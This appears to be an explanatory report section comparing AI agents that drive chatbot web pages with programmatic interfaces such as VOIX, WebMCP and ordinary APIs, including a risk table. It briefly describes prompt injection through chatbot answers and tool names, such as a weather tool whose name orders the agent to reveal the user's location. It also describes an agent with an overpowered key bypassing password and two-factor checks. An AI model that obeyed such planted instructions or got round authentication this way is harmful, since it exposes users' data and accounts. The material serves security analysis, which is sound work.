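An agent can use a signed identity over any of these connections, including the web page. The agent's maker signs each request with a secret key, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent, and the website checks the signature using a published key. The signature identifies the product but doesn't show that the user gave permission, so the chatbot's company would still need a login to know whose account the agent was using.

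### The case for websites built for agents

Lù and colleagues argue that researchers should help design websites for agents instead of only training agents to use websites made for people. A screenshot omits the contents of closed menus, while a page's full code can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, an agent that reads a million-token page at each of 20 steps would cost about $40.

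Ordinary APIs avoid this drawback, but they usually offer fewer actions than the page, so agents have to return to the page for the rest. For example, the official API for Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM) manages notebooks but offers no documented way to ask questions about their contents. An agent that uploads documents through the API and asks questions on the page needs two sets of credentials, both of which the developer has to protect.

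Lù and colleagues propose a standard "agentic web interface". Agents would have their own permissions, users would confirm destructive actions such as deleting an account, and a queue would limit how many agents use a site at once. On a chatbot's site, separate permissions could let the coding agent ask questions but not open old conversations. An ordinary login can't allow one without the other. Lù and colleagues argue for trying such interfaces but deliberately include no prototype, so the paper isn't evidence that they work.

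*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) introduces VOIX, which puts part of the idea into practice by adding two elements to HTML, the language of web pages. One declares an action and its inputs, and the other describes the parts of the page's current state that the agent needs to know. The agent sees only what the site declares, and the site doesn't receive the user's conversation with the agent. If a chatbot's page used VOIX, the titles of old conversations wouldn't have to reach the coding agent's company. The chatbot's company would still receive the prompt, including any customer names the agent put in it.

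The researchers tested VOIX in a three-day event where 16 developers, in six teams, built six working applications, including a drawing tool and a fitness planner. The developers gave VOIX an average usability score of 72.34, a little above the industry average of 68.

The researchers then timed 11 tasks in three of these applications:

| System | Tasks completed | Time per completed task |
|---|---|---|
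| VOIX | 11 of 11 | 0.9 to 14.4 seconds |
| Perplexity's Comet | 10 of 11 | 4.4 to 230 seconds |
| BrowserGym, a research framework | 9 of 11 | 4.3 seconds to 21 minutes |

This comparison favours VOIX, because the teams had built the applications around actions that VOIX could call. The researchers also timed each task only once per system, and they ran VOIX and BrowserGym on different models. Calling "rotate" is still plausibly faster than finding the right control on a drawing page. A programmatic connection would speed up a code review much less, since the agent spends most of the time waiting for the chatbot to answer.

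The test didn't cover security. Schultze and colleagues also warn that declared actions can stop matching the visible page when developers update one and forget the other.

### WebMCP in late 2026

WebMCP applies the same idea in commercial browsers. A page registers each action with a formal definition of its inputs and expected outputs (Chrome for Developers, 2026). A chatbot's page could declare an action named "ask", with fields for the model, the prompt and the files, and return the answer once it was complete. The coding agent wouldn't need to find the send button or watch for the text to stop changing.

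Long answers may be awkward to return, though. Security guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that an action return no more than 1,500 characters, to avoid triggering agents' safeguards. A 5,000-token review is roughly 20,000 characters, so the page would have to exceed the recommended length or split the review into more than a dozen pieces.

Chrome and Edge were both running public trials of WebMCP in early November, according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that OpenAI added support for it to the built-in browser of ChatGPT's desktop app on 25 August, under the name "site tools". Site tools use the user's signed-in session on the website. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it shares personal information or sends a message, and users can turn site tools off (OpenAI's *Using site tools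 in the ChatGPT desktop app*). WebMCP reduces the risk of misclicks but doesn't remove it, because ChatGPT may go back to ordinary browsing if a page offers no suitable action.

WebMCP is not yet a web standard, and its draft specification (W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, *WebMCP*) states that it isn't on the standards track of the W3C, the web's main standards body. Safari's team formally opposed it in June, according to Grigsby (2026), *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. The team would rather improve the labels and structure of ordinary pages, which would also help people who use screen readers. The team also objects that agents using WebMCP would still choose actions from descriptions in ordinary language, with no guarantee that an action matches its description (quoted in hidde.blog, *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*).

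The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features, has not reached a final position on WebMCP. In interim comments from 26 October, included in the public record of the review (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2026), the group accepts that agents can be slow and unreliable on ordinary pages and that WebMCP addresses this. But it worries that sites might add functions that only agents can use and that users don't know about.

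The same record contains a disagreement about which risks WebMCP is responsible for. Farolino, a Google engineer working on the proposal, argued that most of the security concerns come from agents in general, since a careless agent can already type a social security number into a pizza site. Atkinson, a TAG reviewer, replied that building WebMCP into browsers before anyone has solved these problems would make them worse. Both points have some merit. Without WebMCP, the coding agent could still send a customer's complaint to a chatbot. But OpenAI warns that site tools may offer functions that the page doesn't otherwise have, and that this creates new risks of data theft and prompt injection.

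### Which risks remain

The last column of this table applies if the developer uses an ordinary API with a key that lets software do nothing except send requests to the model.

| Risk | Web page | Programmatic connection |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the wrong button | The agent has to find the controls | Removed |
| Using an unfinished answer | The agent infers completion from the page | Removed, if the software checks the status |
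| Getting an answer from the wrong model | Menus and usage limits can change the model | Reduced |
| False answers | The chatbot can be wrong, or share the agent's mistake | Reduced slightly |
| Planted instructions in the answer | The chatbot may repeat text from outsiders | Unchanged |
| Sending unnecessary files or details | The agent chooses what to send | Unchanged |
| Exposing old conversations | Screenshots and memory can reveal them | Removed |
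| Long retention and use for training | Depends on the account's settings | Reduced |
| Stolen credentials | A cookie can open the whole account | Reduced |
| Breaking the provider's rules | The terms may forbid automation | Reduced |
| Harmful changes to the shop's code | The agent can edit files and run commands | Unchanged |
| Nobody notices a problem in time | The user can watch but often doesn't | Unchanged |

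An API request names the model, so the agent can't pick the wrong entry from a menu. The company can still change the system behind that name, though Grok's API was steadier than its web page in Scarso and colleagues' test.

A programmatic connection would make false answers only slightly less common, judging by Wang and colleagues' comparison of the page and the API. A structured format doesn't help much with the remaining false answers. It can guarantee that the field for a line number contains a number, but that number may still point to the wrong line.

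A structured reply can also contain a planted instruction. In the public competition described earlier, agents that called tools resisted attacks no better than agents that used a screen. Protocols with named tools give attackers another place to plant instructions. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose name includes an order to reveal the user's location.

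Chrome's guidance is that sites should mark actions that return outside material as untrusted. This would include actions that return a chatbot's answer. The mark can help only if the site applies it and the agent takes it into account, and similar markers didn't help in Lee and colleagues' tests.

Whether a programmatic connection removes the risk of stolen credentials depends on what the API key allows. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with an overly powerful key could bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that protect the same functions on a website. A key can also make a loop more expensive. If the coding agent gets stuck in one on the chat page, it uses up the subscription's allowance, but with an API key it can run up a large bill, so the developer should set a spending limit.

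The provider's rules would also still apply. A company that sells API access has agreed to let software call its models, but it can still restrict distillation or withdraw access, as Anthropic reportedly did to Windsurf.

### Why people may still use the page

A programmatic connection doesn't help if the provider won't offer one. Midjourney, for example, forbids automated access, so it has little reason to declare actions for agents. Lù and colleagues expect websites to adopt agent interfaces partly because they would reduce the load on servers. That incentive is probably weaker for chatbots, because most of the cost comes from running the model, which is necessary with either kind of interface.

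Price is a better reason to use the page, at least for people who ask many questions. But a subscription may now cover some API use, since the documentation menu in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* lists a guide called "API credits for ChatGPT subscribers". If the credits pay for a useful number of reviews, subscribers will have less reason to automate the chat page.

The driving agent also spends tokens reading the page. If the page takes 20,000 tokens to represent and the agent reads it 20 times, at $4 per million tokens the reading costs $1.60, more than five times the 30 cents that the review would cost through the API. A script such as Oracle's avoids most of this cost. In the W3C review, Levin, who was arguing for WebMCP, reported a benchmark by his company in which agents working from the page's structure cost about 5 to 10 times as much per task as agents using WebMCP. The company's interest in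 the result is a reason for caution, but the direction fits the arithmetic.

People can use a web page without learning to manage keys or install servers. Hoeijmakers, who isn't a software developer, wants agents to handle ordinary browser work that would never justify a custom integration. Even Safari's interface requires the user to change developer settings and enter a command. WebMCP comes closer to removing the need for setup, because ChatGPT finds a page's actions automatically and the user can see them listed in the address bar. But Tiwari (2026) notes in *WebMCP in 2026* that these actions exist only while the page is open and run with all the permissions of the user's session. If a chatbot offered an "ask" action through WebMCP, the developer would avoid the setup, but her agent would still use her personal account.
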